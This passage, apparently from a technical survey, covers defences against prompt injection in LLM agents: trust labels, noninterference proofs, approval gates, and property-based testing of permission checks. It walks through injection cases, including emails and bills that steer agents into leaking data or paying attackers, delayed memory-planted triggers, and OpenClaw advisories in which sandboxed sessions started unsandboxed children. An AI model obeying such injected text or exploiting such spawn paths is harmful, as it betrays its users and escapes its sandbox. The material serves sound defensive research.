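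The property for a new turn is stronger than the invariant the earlier TLA+ model checks. In that model, `EndTurn` sets `trust` to 1 and `seen` to 0, so the invariant holds even if the hostile page is still in the conversation when the next turn starts. An engineer can close this gap by adding a variable, `holds`, which is 1 as long as a conversation contains untrusted content. The new invariant is that `trust(a)` must be 0 whenever `holds(a)` is 1. A new turn may set `trust` back to 1 only if the runtime also removes the untrusted content.

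For reloaded history, the property in the table must hold for a label that the runtime stores and checks itself. *Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a runtime that wraps untrusted attachments in a frame marking them as data, and restores the frame whenever it reloads or compresses the conversation. This is useful, but it relies on the model to heed the frame. Dongol proves that such marking cannot protect an agent against a worst-case model, because the model may obey marked text just as it would obey the original.

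Summaries are easy to mislabel because a model writes them. If a hostile page was in the model's context, it could have affected any sentence in the summary, including those about trusted messages. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for agents, lets an agent condense stored content into a summary with a fixed format, but the summary remains untrusted.

Their main concern is a delayed attack. In the Trojan Hippo benchmark, a single untrusted tool call plants text in an agent's memory, and the text takes effect only in a later session. *Trident* (2026), an agent design with three separate models, guards against this by treating everything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted. It also tracks effects inside tools. For example, if an agent pays an amount found in an email, the account balance becomes untrusted, because someone could work out the amount by comparing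 balances.

Messages between agents need the same treatment in both directions. In LLMbda, a program can *fork* a conversation, let a model read something in the copy, and then discard the copy. The answer keeps its untrusted label, but the original conversation remains trusted until the program sends it the answer. A parent agent can therefore use a child to read a hostile page without losing its permissions, provided it passes the child's answer along without reading it.

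### Resetting by turn, by session and by task

A label that never recovered would eventually make every long-running agent useless. Published designs differ in when they let removed permissions return:

| Reset | When permissions return | What has to hold for this to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| By turn (Assuncao) | In the next turn without a new attachment | The old attachment no longer affects the model |
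| By session (Dongol) | When the model starts again with an empty context | The runtime has cleared everything the model retained |
| By task (Silverlock) | Only in a newly authorised task | The new task correctly classifies everything it takes over |

Under Assuncao's scheme, an agent can't write files or run commands in a turn that brings in an untrusted attachment, whatever the user's role. The agent regains these abilities automatically in the next turn. But if the attachment is still in the history, an instruction in it such as "do this after the next message" gets round the restriction. The scheme therefore limits immediate damage but doesn't meet the stronger property in the table.

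In one of Dongol's examples, an agent handles requests in a loop and loses its send tool whenever it reads an email. The user's next request restores the tool while the previous email is still in the model's context, and an injection in that email can then make the agent send private data. Starting a fresh session for each request prevents the leak.

A session in this sense can be much shorter than a turn. An agent that answers twenty emails in one turn could start a new session for each, and its trust bit would rise nineteen times before it replied to the user. These rises break the second invariant but can be safe, because the text that lowered the bit is no longer in the model's context. The invariant also allows the bit to be reset at a new turn, which can be unsafe if that text is still there. For a runtime with fresh sessions, "trust never rises while the untrusted content remains"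 is a better rule than "trust never rises within a turn".

Dongol also proves a general theorem about *fences*, monitors that remove tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. If the fence removes every tool that an injection could call and never restores any, an injection can reveal a difference in the user's data only if the reference agent would also reveal it for some input from the attacker. A version for endless loops lets the tools return in fresh sessions, provided the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked both theorems.

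The theorem assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injection causes a single call, and that the model can't decide when to obey an injection by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers. It doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, which include most coding agents. The stale-email example is still relevant to those agents, because a real runtime can make the same mistake.

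Silverlock's ratchet has the widest scope. All the agents working on a task share one state, so when one of them triggers a restriction, the others lose the same permissions. A policy names the events that trigger restrictions. The ratchet is mainly meant to stop data from leaving, so the typical trigger is reading sensitive records, but a policy could also name reading untrusted pages. Work that needs a removed permission must start as a new task, and the data it takes along keeps a classification at least as strict as before unless someone authorised lowers it. If any of that data is unclassified, the new task starts with restrictions or does not start at all. The design has no proof, and its safety depends on the data being classified correctly.

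### Influence that no label records

A runtime can combine labels correctly every time and still miss an influence. In the following program, `page` is untrusted and everything else starts as trusted:

```python
deploy = True
pending = True
if "approved" in page:
    pending = False
if pending:
    deploy = False
if deploy:
    push_to_production()
```

The runtime marks a variable as untrusted if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. These are the results for two different pages:

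| Variable | Page contains "approved" | Page does not |
|---|---|---|
| `pending` | False, untrusted | True, trusted |
| `deploy` | **True, trusted** | **False, trusted** |

The page's content determines whether the program pushes to production, yet `deploy` is trusted in both runs. When the page contains "approved", the program skips the line that changes `deploy`, so the runtime has no change to label. No label loses its U mark in either run, so the second invariant holds in both.

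Fenton described this pattern in 1974. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, a well-known defence for agents, where it would let an injected instruction reveal whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. The same thing can happen between agents. If a child reports a problem only when a page contains certain words, the parent also learns something about the page when the child stays silent, but there is no message to label.

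A single label for the whole conversation avoids this problem inside the conversation. The problem returns when a runtime tracks individual values more finely.

### Noninterference

Noninterference rules out such hidden influence. For trust, it requires that for any two runs r₁ and r₂:

trusted inputs(r₁) = trusted inputs(r₂) ⇒ trusted outputs(r₁) = trusted outputs(r₂)

The untrusted inputs may differ in any way. The deployment program fails this condition, and the two pages in the table are the counterexample.

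To test the condition, an engineer runs the agent twice with different untrusted content and compares the outputs that have a trusted label. A language model's replies are partly random, so two runs may also differ by chance, and the test needs a stand-in for the model that always gives the same reply to the same conversation. LLMbda's interpreter takes the source of replies as an argument, so the stand-in is easy to supply. If the trusted outputs differ, the engineer has found a real violation, but a match rules out a violation only for those two inputs. Proofs that a design leaks can supply good test cases. Each of Dongol's refutations of a design's security, for example, consists of two secrets, one attacker's message and an observation that differs between the runs.

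Engineers usually prove noninterference by induction over pairs of states. Two runs start with the same trusted values, and the engineer shows that every pair of matching steps keeps those values equal. In the deployment program, the induction fails at the fourth line, after which `pending` is untrusted in one run and trusted in the other.

A strict runtime would stop the program there, because it forbids code in an untrusted branch from changing a trusted variable. LLMbda applies this rule to conversations. If the choice to send a message depended on untrusted data, the runtime blocks that message from entering a trusted conversation.

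The rule leaves a small gap, because the program now stops for one page and finishes for the other. Most noninterference theorems are *termination-insensitive*, meaning that they allow untrusted data to affect whether a run finishes but not what it produces. The gap can grow if something outside the checked system keeps restarting the program. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed runs from ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time.

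### CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, started the current work on tracking information flow in agents. They built on Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools and another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program from the user's request before either model reads untrusted data. An interpreter labels the program's values and checks them before each tool call. FIDES labels messages and tool results, and can hide untrusted results from the planning model.

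According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for only one fixed agent loop, and its guarantee for secrets ignores leaks through branches. They add that CaMeL can run whatever program its model writes but has no noninterference theorem.

LLMbda's theorem covers every program in its language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Three rules make this possible:

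- Sending a value to a conversation joins the value's label to the conversation's.
- A model's reply runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so code from a hostile conversation can't produce trusted values.
- Clearing a conversation resets its label, but only as far as the label of the decision to clear it. If untrusted data caused the program to clear the conversation, the empty conversation is still untrusted.

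The theorem compares probabilities because the replies are random. Garby and colleagues imagine a version of the language that skips any computation as soon as it becomes untrusted. This version gives each result with the same probability whatever the untrusted input was, and that probability is at least as high as in the real language. Changing the untrusted input can therefore change the real probabilities only to the extent that runs fail to finish. If an agent fails to finish 2% of the time with one page and 4% with another, the statistical distance between its trusted results (half the sum of all differences in probability) is at most 3%.

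Lean checked these proofs, and the interpreter that runs the agents is itself a Lean function. Another theorem shows that the interpreter produces results with exactly the probabilities given by the language's definition. The theorems don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. They also assume that the developer labels each source correctly, and they treat tools as part of the program rather than as outside services.

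Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran everything three times, though some of the attacked CaMeL runs didn't finish. With GPT-5.2, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, labels always enforced | 36 of 48 | 281 of 432 |
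| CaMeL without its policy checks | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 |

Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. About two thirds of the attacks needed tools that the agent's plan never called, so they would probably have failed even without labels. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

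Part of Randori's score comes from an operation called `endorse`, which marks an untrusted value as trusted. Its planning model writes these endorsements into the plan before the agent reads any outside data. Another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 36 of 48 tasks with endorsements and 30 without them. When a plan uses `endorse`, the theorem still guarantees that endorsing a value cannot reveal a secret, but it no longer limits the influence of untrusted data.

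### Endorsement by approval

Many systems let a person do the endorsing. The approval has to be narrow, as another of Dongol's examples shows. A user reads a reply and approves it, and the agent is about to send it. If the approval covers the next use of the send tool, an injected call can use it first, sending private data and leaving the real reply blocked. If it covers only that exact message, an injected call can at most send the approved reply. (An attacker who can time messages might still learn whether the private data happened to equal the reply, because it would then arrive one step early.)

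Jiang and colleagues base *PerMIT* on approvals of exact values. The agent sees untrusted memories only as opaque references. To read one, or to use it in a sensitive tool, the agent must first get it through a gate that displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. They prove two theorems about the gate:

- **Action integrity.** Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is something the user typed, or something the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool.
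- **Reasoning integrity.** Suppose two runs have the same starting state, typed inputs and random choices but different untrusted content. If the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent behaves the same way in both.

Reasoning integrity is a form of noninterference with an exception for whatever the gate displays. If a user approves a memory that contains a hostile instruction, the agent can follow that instruction without violating the theorem.

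Action integrity has a less obvious limit, which is that an approval applies to a value and a tool, but not to a purpose, a time or the other arguments of the call. Suppose a user has approved paying 20 euros to Anna and 900 euros to a landlord. Both names and both amounts are now approved for the payment tool, so a payment of 900 euros to Anna satisfies the theorem without further approval. Requiring approval of the complete call would prevent this. *Trident* does this, and each approval permits one call.

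A language model can also make the gate's decisions in place of a person. On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded when the agent's own model or a small separate model made the decisions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who learns to persuade that model. In *PerMIT*'s shared version, a memory that enough users have approved for a tool becomes available to everyone without further approval, so a user's agent may trust content that the user has never seen. Lean checked the theorems only for a single user. The evidence for the shared version comes from simulations and from proofs outside Lean that rely on explicit assumptions.

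### What one untrusted page costs

With a single trust bit, one web page can disable an agent for the rest of a session. An assistant that loses its email tool when it reads an email can summarise messages but never answer them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo in which a bill contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker as well. Removing the payment tool when the agent reads the bill prevents the theft but also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill without paying the attacker, although an injection could still make it pay a listed company twice.

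Security proofs don't show when a monitor blocks useful work. Dongol's theorem compares an agent with a reference under the same monitor, so any useful work the monitor blocks is missing from both.

One way to limit the damage is to label each item in memory separately. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that does this. In the paper's example, one agent reviews a hostile comment on a code change and stores a summary of it. Another agent later treats the summary as fact and deploys malicious code. If the summary has its own label, the runtime can recognise it as untrusted, while the rest of the memory stays usable.

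Item labels are useful only if a conversation takes on the label of every item the agent reads. Separate labels therefore help agents that can avoid untrusted items, but do little for an agent that has to read one.

*Trident* is also meant to help such agents. Its planning model never receives untrusted text, only handles, which are names for stored values. To get information about an email, it sends a second model a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice, or which of three known suppliers sent it. A monitor counts each answer against a budget in bits, according to the number of possible answers. These two questions use 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 bits, because an attacker who controls the email can choose among 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of answers. A second budget covers feedback such as whether a call succeeded.

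The planner can still use the text by putting a handle into the body of an email without reading its contents, and the monitor checks the value's label before each tool call. The planner's decisions don't become untrusted, so one page can't disable everything that follows. *Trident* gives up noninterference for these decisions and proves a weaker bound instead. With budgets of β and σ bits, and everything else fixed, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, only one sequence is possible and noninterference holds again.

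*Trident*'s researchers compared it with CaMeL and FIDES on ReplanInject, their own benchmark of 45 tasks, such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". In nearly all of them, the untrusted text has to decide part of the plan. These are the results under attack, with every request for approval granted:

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
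|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | **75.2%** | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| *Trident* | **54.2%** | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES were almost perfectly secure but completed few tasks, largely because the benchmark consists of the kind of task they restrict most. On AgentDojo, where only 20 of 97 tasks depend on untrusted data in this way, CaMeL completed 46.4% and 50.8% under attack. The researchers deliberately chose older models because newer ones resist many of these attacks without help. If users had rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, no attack on *Trident* or on FIDES with approvals would have succeeded in this test.

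The budgets did not affect these results, because the researchers set them too high to stop any run. The protection came from hiding the text, from the policies on tool calls and from the approvals. A typical ReplanInject task used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback. Even the low end, 24 bits in total, allows 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) different sequences of actions, so a realistic budget rules out very little. A low budget wouldn't be enough alone either, since a single bit can determine whether the agent takes a harmful action that the policy permits.

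## Property-based testing of the runtime's code

Most proofs so far cover a model of a runtime, or a runtime that researchers wrote to be verified. Widely used agents run on ordinary TypeScript, Rust or Python code, which testing can check as it stands. Few projects test this code for security. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a finding that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover non-functional requirements, which include security, privacy and performance.

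An ordinary test checks one input that a developer thought of. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a general statement on each.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

Claessen and Hughes presented *QuickCheck*, a testing tool for Haskell, in 2000. The programmer writes a property as a function, and QuickCheck runs it on random inputs. Hypothesis does the same for Python, and Hegel, which builds on Hypothesis, does it for Rust.

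*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) explains the parts of a property-based test using a sorting function as an example. A generator produces lists of integers, including empty lists and lists with duplicates. An oracle, which decides whether a result is acceptable, checks that the output is in order. A function that loses some of the numbers would pass this check, so a good test also checks that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

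When a test fails, the library shrinks the input by trying smaller versions and keeping any that still fail, until it can't simplify further. A developer might then debug a list of two numbers, for example, instead of forty.

Naziri and colleagues advise generating only valid inputs, since a failure on an invalid one is usually a false alarm. For a permission check, valid inputs must include requests that the runtime should refuse. A generator that gives a child only permissions its parent holds will never expose a missing check.

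### A stateful test of the three agents

A permission fault often appears only after several actions in a particular order. In stateful testing, the developer lists the possible actions and the library looks for a sequence that fails. Hypothesis' *Stateful testing* describes this as generating "not just data but entire tests".

A generator of tool calls acts as the arbitrary chooser in place of the language model, so the test needs no API key and costs nothing per call. Here is the three-agent example, connected to real code:

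```python
from itertools import combinations
from hypothesis import strategies as st
from hypothesis.stateful import (
    RuleBasedStateMachine, invariant, precondition, rule)

PERMS = ["read", "write", "net"]
SETS  = [frozenset(c) for k in range(4) for c in combinations(PERMS, k)]
AGENT = st.integers(0, 2)
PERM  = st.sampled_from(PERMS)

class ThreeAgents(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    def __init__(self):
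        super().__init__()
        self.rt = Runtime(root=frozenset(PERMS))   # the real code
        self.seen = set()                          # the test's own record

    def running(self, i):
        return i < len(self.rt.agents)

    @precondition(lambda self: len(self.rt.agents) < 3)
    @rule(request=st.sampled_from(SETS))
    def start(self, request):
        n = len(self.rt.agents)
        self.rt.start_child(n - 1, request)        # the runtime may refuse
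        if self.running(n) and n - 1 in self.seen:
            self.seen.add(n)

    @rule(perm=PERM)
    def revoke(self, perm):
        self.rt.revoke(0, perm)

    @rule(i=AGENT, trusted=st.booleans())
    def receive(self, i, trusted):
        if self.running(i):
            self.rt.receive(i, trusted)
            if not trusted:
                self.seen.add(i)

    @rule(i=AGENT, perm=PERM)
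    def call_tool(self, i, perm):
        if self.running(i):
            ran = self.rt.call_tool(i, perm)
            assert not ran or perm in self.rt.agents[i].perms

    @rule()
    def end_turn(self):
        self.rt.end_turn()
        self.seen.clear()

    @invariant()
    def attenuation(self):
        p = [a.perms for a in self.rt.agents]
        assert all(child <= parent for parent, child in zip(p, p[1:]))

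    @invariant()
    def trust_falls(self):
        assert all(self.rt.agents[i].trust == 0 for i in self.seen)

TestThreeAgents = ThreeAgents.TestCase
```

Each `rule` is an action, and Hypothesis chooses both the actions and their arguments. It runs the two functions marked `invariant` after every action. The precondition stops it from wasting steps on a fourth agent.

`receive` also delivers trusted content, to catch a runtime that stores only the latest label. `call_tool` tests whether the runtime uses its permission table, because a runtime could keep accurate records and never check them. `end_turn` clears the test's record, which is correct only if the runtime also discards the conversation.

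Suppose revocation reaches only the root agent, as in the first TLA+ model. Hypothesis might find the fault with this sequence:

1. Agent 0 calls a tool that needs net.
2. Agent 0 starts agent 1 with read and net.
3. Agent 1 receives an untrusted page.
4. Agent 1 starts agent 2 with net.
5. The user revokes write.
6. The user revokes net.

Shrinking removes steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, which are unnecessary, and then simplifies the values, so the developer probably sees "start a child with read, revoke read". TLC found an equally short trace in the model, but this one is a failing run of the product.

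A runtime that refuses every request passes the test above. To catch that, the test can predict each answer and compare it with the runtime's. The example in Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* works this way, applying each operation both to a database and to a simple Python dictionary that should hold the same values. Here, the test would keep its own list of each agent's permissions and require `start_child` to succeed exactly when the request is within the parent's permissions. The list has to be separate from the runtime's records because, if a bug gave the parent an extra permission, a prediction based on those records would contain the same mistake.

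The test runs one action at a time, so it can't find the race in which a revocation happens after the check but before the child starts. To catch it, a developer can split `start` into two rules, one for the check and one for starting the child, if the runtime lets a test pause between them.

### How many sequences are enough

Suppose that the runtime doesn't compare a child's request with its parent's permissions at all. The parent's set and the request are both random, with all eight subsets equally likely. For any one permission, there are four equally likely cases:

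| Parent has it | Child asks for it | Does this expose the missing check? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | **Yes** |
| No | No | No |

All three permissions fall into harmless cases with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64. The other 37 of 64 starts, about 58%, expose the fault. In the three-agent test, the root begins with every permission, so its first child can't exceed it unless a revocation comes first. The 37 in 64 chance applies to the grandchild.

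These odds depend on having only three permissions. Suppose a parent may write to 999 of the 1,000 files in a folder, and each test sequence contains one request for a random file. Only one sequence in a thousand then exposes the missing check. If a fault appears in a fraction p of sequences, the probability that n independent sequences all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000:

| Sequences | Probability that the fault escapes |
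|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Hypothesis runs 100 examples by default, which would usually miss this fault. If a fault appears in a fraction p of sequences, running about 3/p sequences reduces the chance of missing it to 5%. Testing for a fault that appears once in a million sequences therefore takes about three million sequences.

A better generator helps far more than extra runs. If the generator is designed so that half of its requests are for something the parent lacks, the file example fails in about half of the sequences, and a test of ten sequences will miss the fault only about once in a thousand times.

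The probability p also depends on how the generator chooses requests. An attacker who has read the source code may easily reach a fault that random requests reach once in a million times. Passing 3,000 sequences therefore means that a fault the generator triggers in at least one in 1,000 sequences would probably have shown up, not that the runtime is safe with 95% probability.

### Every way to start a child

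In March 2026, OpenClaw, whose published TLA+ claims leave out inheritance, fixed the same kind of omission in its code several times.

The first GitHub advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) reproduces, concerns the function `sessions_spawn`. A sandboxed session could use it to start a child under a different configured agent whose sandbox was off, because the runtime did not check that the child inherited the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), which covers the same flaw, lists every version before 2026.3.1 as affected. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127* (2026), the corrected runtime does not let a sandboxed session start an unsandboxed child.

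A second advisory, GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3, followed a day later. The same function takes a `runtime` argument, which can be `subagent` or `acp`. The `acp` value starts a session on the host machine through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP). According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the root cause was that the `subagent` path enforced sandbox inheritance but the `acp` path had no equivalent check. The fix blocks sandboxed sessions from starting any ACP session.

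The third path was the `/acp spawn` command, which users can type themselves. GitLab's *GHSA-9q36-67vc-rrwg* (2026) records that this command started the session directly, without the check that had been added to `sessions_spawn`.

| Advisory published | How the child starts | What the runtime failed to check or pass on | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | `sessions_spawn`, under another agent | Sandbox inheritance | 2026.3.1 |
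| March 3 | `sessions_spawn` with `runtime="acp"` | Sandbox inheritance | 2026.3.2 |
| March 9 | `/acp spawn` | Sandbox restriction on ACP starts | 2026.3.7 |
| May 4 | ACP session started by a restricted child | Limits on depth, number of children, control scope and target agents | 2026.4.22 |

A property such as "`sessions_spawn` with `runtime="subagent"` preserves the sandbox" could be true throughout the second and third cases. So the property has to cover children however they start, and the generator has to choose the path by which each child starts as well as the settings.

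Suppose a test starts each child through one of three paths, chosen at random, and one path lacks the check. The requester is sandboxed in half of the starts, and the requested child is unsandboxed in half. Each start then exposes the fault with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the probability that fifty starts all miss it is (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 1.3%. If the developer leaves the faulty path out of the test's list of paths, no number of starts will expose the fault.

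Keeping that list complete is the difficult part. The third fix made it easier, because both ACP paths now call one shared guard before they start anything, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26500* (2026). The developers also added tests that check that sandboxed `/acp spawn` requests fail early. These tests guard against that fault returning, but they would not cover a fifth path added later. A private constructor, as in the typestate example, would help more, because a new command could then create an agent only through the function that contains the check.

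It's also easy to forget to test restoring saved state. *Agent libOS* (2026), a capability-based runtime design, lets an agent start from a checkpoint of an earlier one. The restored permissions must stay within the source agent's current ones, and revocations override the permissions saved in the checkpoint. A stateful test can cover this with two more rules, `save` and `restore`. In a typical failure, an agent would be saved with net, net would be revoked, and the restored agent would have net again.

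The May advisory is different because the missing restrictions were outside the sandbox settings. GCVE's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) describes how a restricted child could start an ACP session without passing on the limits on its own depth and number of children. A test that compared only sandbox settings would have passed. A better test compares every field of the grant and fails if someone adds a field without saying how to compare it.

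### Cedar's differential tests

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and reports any difference in their outputs. The developer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, so it is practical to test millions of inputs.

AWS uses property-based testing to connect its proofs about Cedar, the policy language from the solver section, to the engine that applications run. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes a readable Lean model of 1,673 lines and production Rust code of 15,693 lines, including a parser that has no model. The Cedar team proved properties of the model, for example that a forbid rule always overrides a permit, and then tested whether the Rust code gives the same answers.

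Independent random policies and requests would be nearly useless here, because most policies would mention users and files that don't exist. The generator therefore works in order:

1. Draw a schema, which defines the kinds of users, resources and actions.
2. Draw data that fits the schema.
3. Draw a policy and a request that refer to this data.
4. Run both programs and compare their decisions.

Cedar's developers found four bugs while writing proofs, all in the validator, the part that checks policies for type errors. Testing found 21 more:

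| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers give the same decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators give the same result | 4 |
| Printing and then parsing a policy leaves it unchanged | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A policy that passes the validator causes no type errors | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

The six authorizer bugs concerned details such as string lengths and IP addresses, and none was in the rule that combines permits and forbids. Such details can still affect permissions. For example, the Rust code accepted IPv4 addresses with octal numbers and the Lean model did not. Programs disagree about whether `010.0.0.1` means 10.0.0.1 or 8.0.0.1, so a policy that restricts addresses could apply to the wrong machine. When the Rust code and the Lean model differ, either one may be wrong. In another case, the model rejected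 the valid IPv6 address `::`.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, which is probably more useful to other developers than the successes. Three needed inputs that the generators rarely or never produced. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically create. The other three were in functions that no test called. One bug in the first group was in Cedar's `in` operator, which decides whether a user belongs to a group and so directly affects who gets access. Another made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and was found only through the attempt to prove that the validator always finishes.

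Later sources give no higher total. Käldström's April 2026 slides, *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing*, still report "at least 21" bugs found and nine missed. The tests now run for about 12 hours every night, and the project releases nothing unless they pass. The millions of stored test cases also made it feasible to rewrite the authorizer in Go.

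AWS has extended the method to its policy-analysis service. Service developers ported five analyses from Lean to Rust, and daily tests now check the Rust service against the Lean versions, according to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026). Writing and proving the five Lean analyses took one working day because a larger set of verified components already existed.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that AWS compared the new version of a different authorization engine against 10¹⁵ samples from production. Real traffic shows whether a replacement would disrupt existing customers, but it may contain few of the unusual requests an attacker would try, so a generator is still needed.

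Differential testing covers only the code that its test inputs pass through. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) described a flaw in CedarJava, which passes requests from Java programs to the Rust engine. Under certain circumstances, a plain record could turn into an entity, such as a user, on the way. The engine could then correctly evaluate a request that differed from the one the Java program meant to send. An agent runtime does a similar conversion when it turns a model's text into a structured tool call, so its tests should start from the text.

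### Tests that language models write

Writing properties and generators takes effort, and researchers have tried having language models do it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests and examine each failure before reporting it. Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with newer models on ten programs, including databases, compilers and OpenSSH.

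*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests agent frameworks directly. It uses type definitions and examples of real usage to generate unusual inputs that the framework should accept. It also adds assertions about the expected behaviour, because many faults in these frameworks produce a wrong answer without a crash. In one example, LangChain's parser receives several kinds of tool call and has to find the one with a given name. When a test fails, a second agent reads the documentation and source code, runs small experiments, and decides whether the failure is a bug or a misuse of the framework.

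| Study | Code tested | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 100 Python packages | 984 | In a sample of 50, 28 were valid and 16 worth reporting |
| Naziri and colleagues | 10 programs | 180 | 65 confirmed, 3 rejected, 44 duplicates, 68 awaiting a response |
| Long and colleagues | LangChain, LlamaIndex, CrewAI | 40 | 30 confirmed, of which developers fixed 26 |

The false-alarm rates are hard to compare. Maaz and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of reports before drawing the 2025 sample, and 22 of its 50 reports were still wrong. Among the 21 reports that a language model scored highest, only three were wrong. Naziri and colleagues counted maintainers' decisions, which are better evidence, but half of the reports that weren't duplicates had no decision yet. Of the cases that LogicHunter's second agent classified as bugs, 91.17% were real bugs, compared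 with 29.27% for the best method that could not investigate cases itself.

These studies provide almost no evidence about permission faults. None of the five reports that Maaz and colleagues sent to maintainers concerned permissions. Naziri and colleagues did not test an agent runtime. Long and colleagues did, but their totals do not separate permission faults from other faults.

Such a tool may also find little in these frameworks. *Delegation Without Trust* tested four of them with a scripted agent in place of the model and found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to limit what one agent passes to another. A tool that compares code with its documentation can't report a missing limit if the documentation never describes one. The application developer has to add the permission check and write the property that tests it.

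The money and time required are low enough to make that worthwhile. Maaz and colleagues paid $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug. With a model's help, Naziri and colleagues needed only about 30 minutes per group of programs to write the code that connects the tests to databases, compilers or system software.

### Tests that pass on faulty code

Tests can run every line of the permission check without testing it thoroughly. Cedar's developers reached full line coverage with one input generator, but then found that many of its inputs only triggered error handling. Another generator produced policies in which 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

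The simplest protection against checks that are never exercised is to count what the generator produces. Claessen and Hughes built this into QuickCheck, which can show how the random inputs are distributed. For the three-agent test, it would be useful to count how many starts the runtime refused, how many revocations took a permission from a running child, and how often trusted content followed untrusted content. If any of these counts is zero, the test has not exercised the corresponding check.

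Planting a fault is an even more convincing way to evaluate a test. If a developer deletes the comparison in `start_child` and the test still passes, the test does not verify that comparison. OpenClaw's deliberately broken TLA+ models serve the same purpose. The fault is worth planting separately in each start path, since a test can detect it on one path and miss it on another.

The property may also repeat the mistake in the code. The prompt that Maaz and colleagues wrote tells the agent to "only test properties that the code is explicitly claiming to have". This reduces false alarms, but a missing check leaves no claim behind. Suppose a model reads a runtime in which only the `subagent` path enforces the sandbox. It may reasonably write this property:

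```python
if path == "subagent":
    assert child.sandboxed or not parent.sandboxed
```

The test passes and encodes the omission as expected behaviour. Someone who later adds the missing check to the other path won't learn that the test should change. To avoid this, a person should write the permission property from the security policy before looking at the code. The model can then do the more laborious work of writing generators and finding start paths.

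The opposite error also occurs. Maaz and colleagues' agent expected a class in a popular Python library to behave like a dictionary because of its name and parent class, but the library's maintainers had never intended it to. A suspicious result like this about permissions deserves a human decision even if the code does what its author intended, because that intention may be wrong.

Mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system, can also hide faults. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the language model with a mock that gives prepared answers. They record each step the agent takes and check the recording automatically, so the test gives the same result every time and can run whenever the code changes. This works well for checks such as whether the runtime refuses a particular forbidden call. But the mock makes only the requests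 its author wrote down, and an author who forgot about `/acp spawn` in the code will probably forget it in the mock too. A tool-call generator also serves as a mock, and it avoids this limitation if its list of actions is complete.

Tests of these invariants can safely mock the model, but mocking the permission check, the sandbox or the storage is much riskier. A mock sandbox may record that a child should run in a sandbox, while the real one fails to start and the child runs without it. Tests with a mock database that completes every write immediately can't show what happens when two approvals arrive together.

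The tools pose the same problem. The earlier `read_page` tool posts usage data, but a mock of it would only return a page, so the test would pass for an agent without the net permission. To catch the leak, a developer has to run at least some sequences with the real tool on a disposable machine and record the network traffic.

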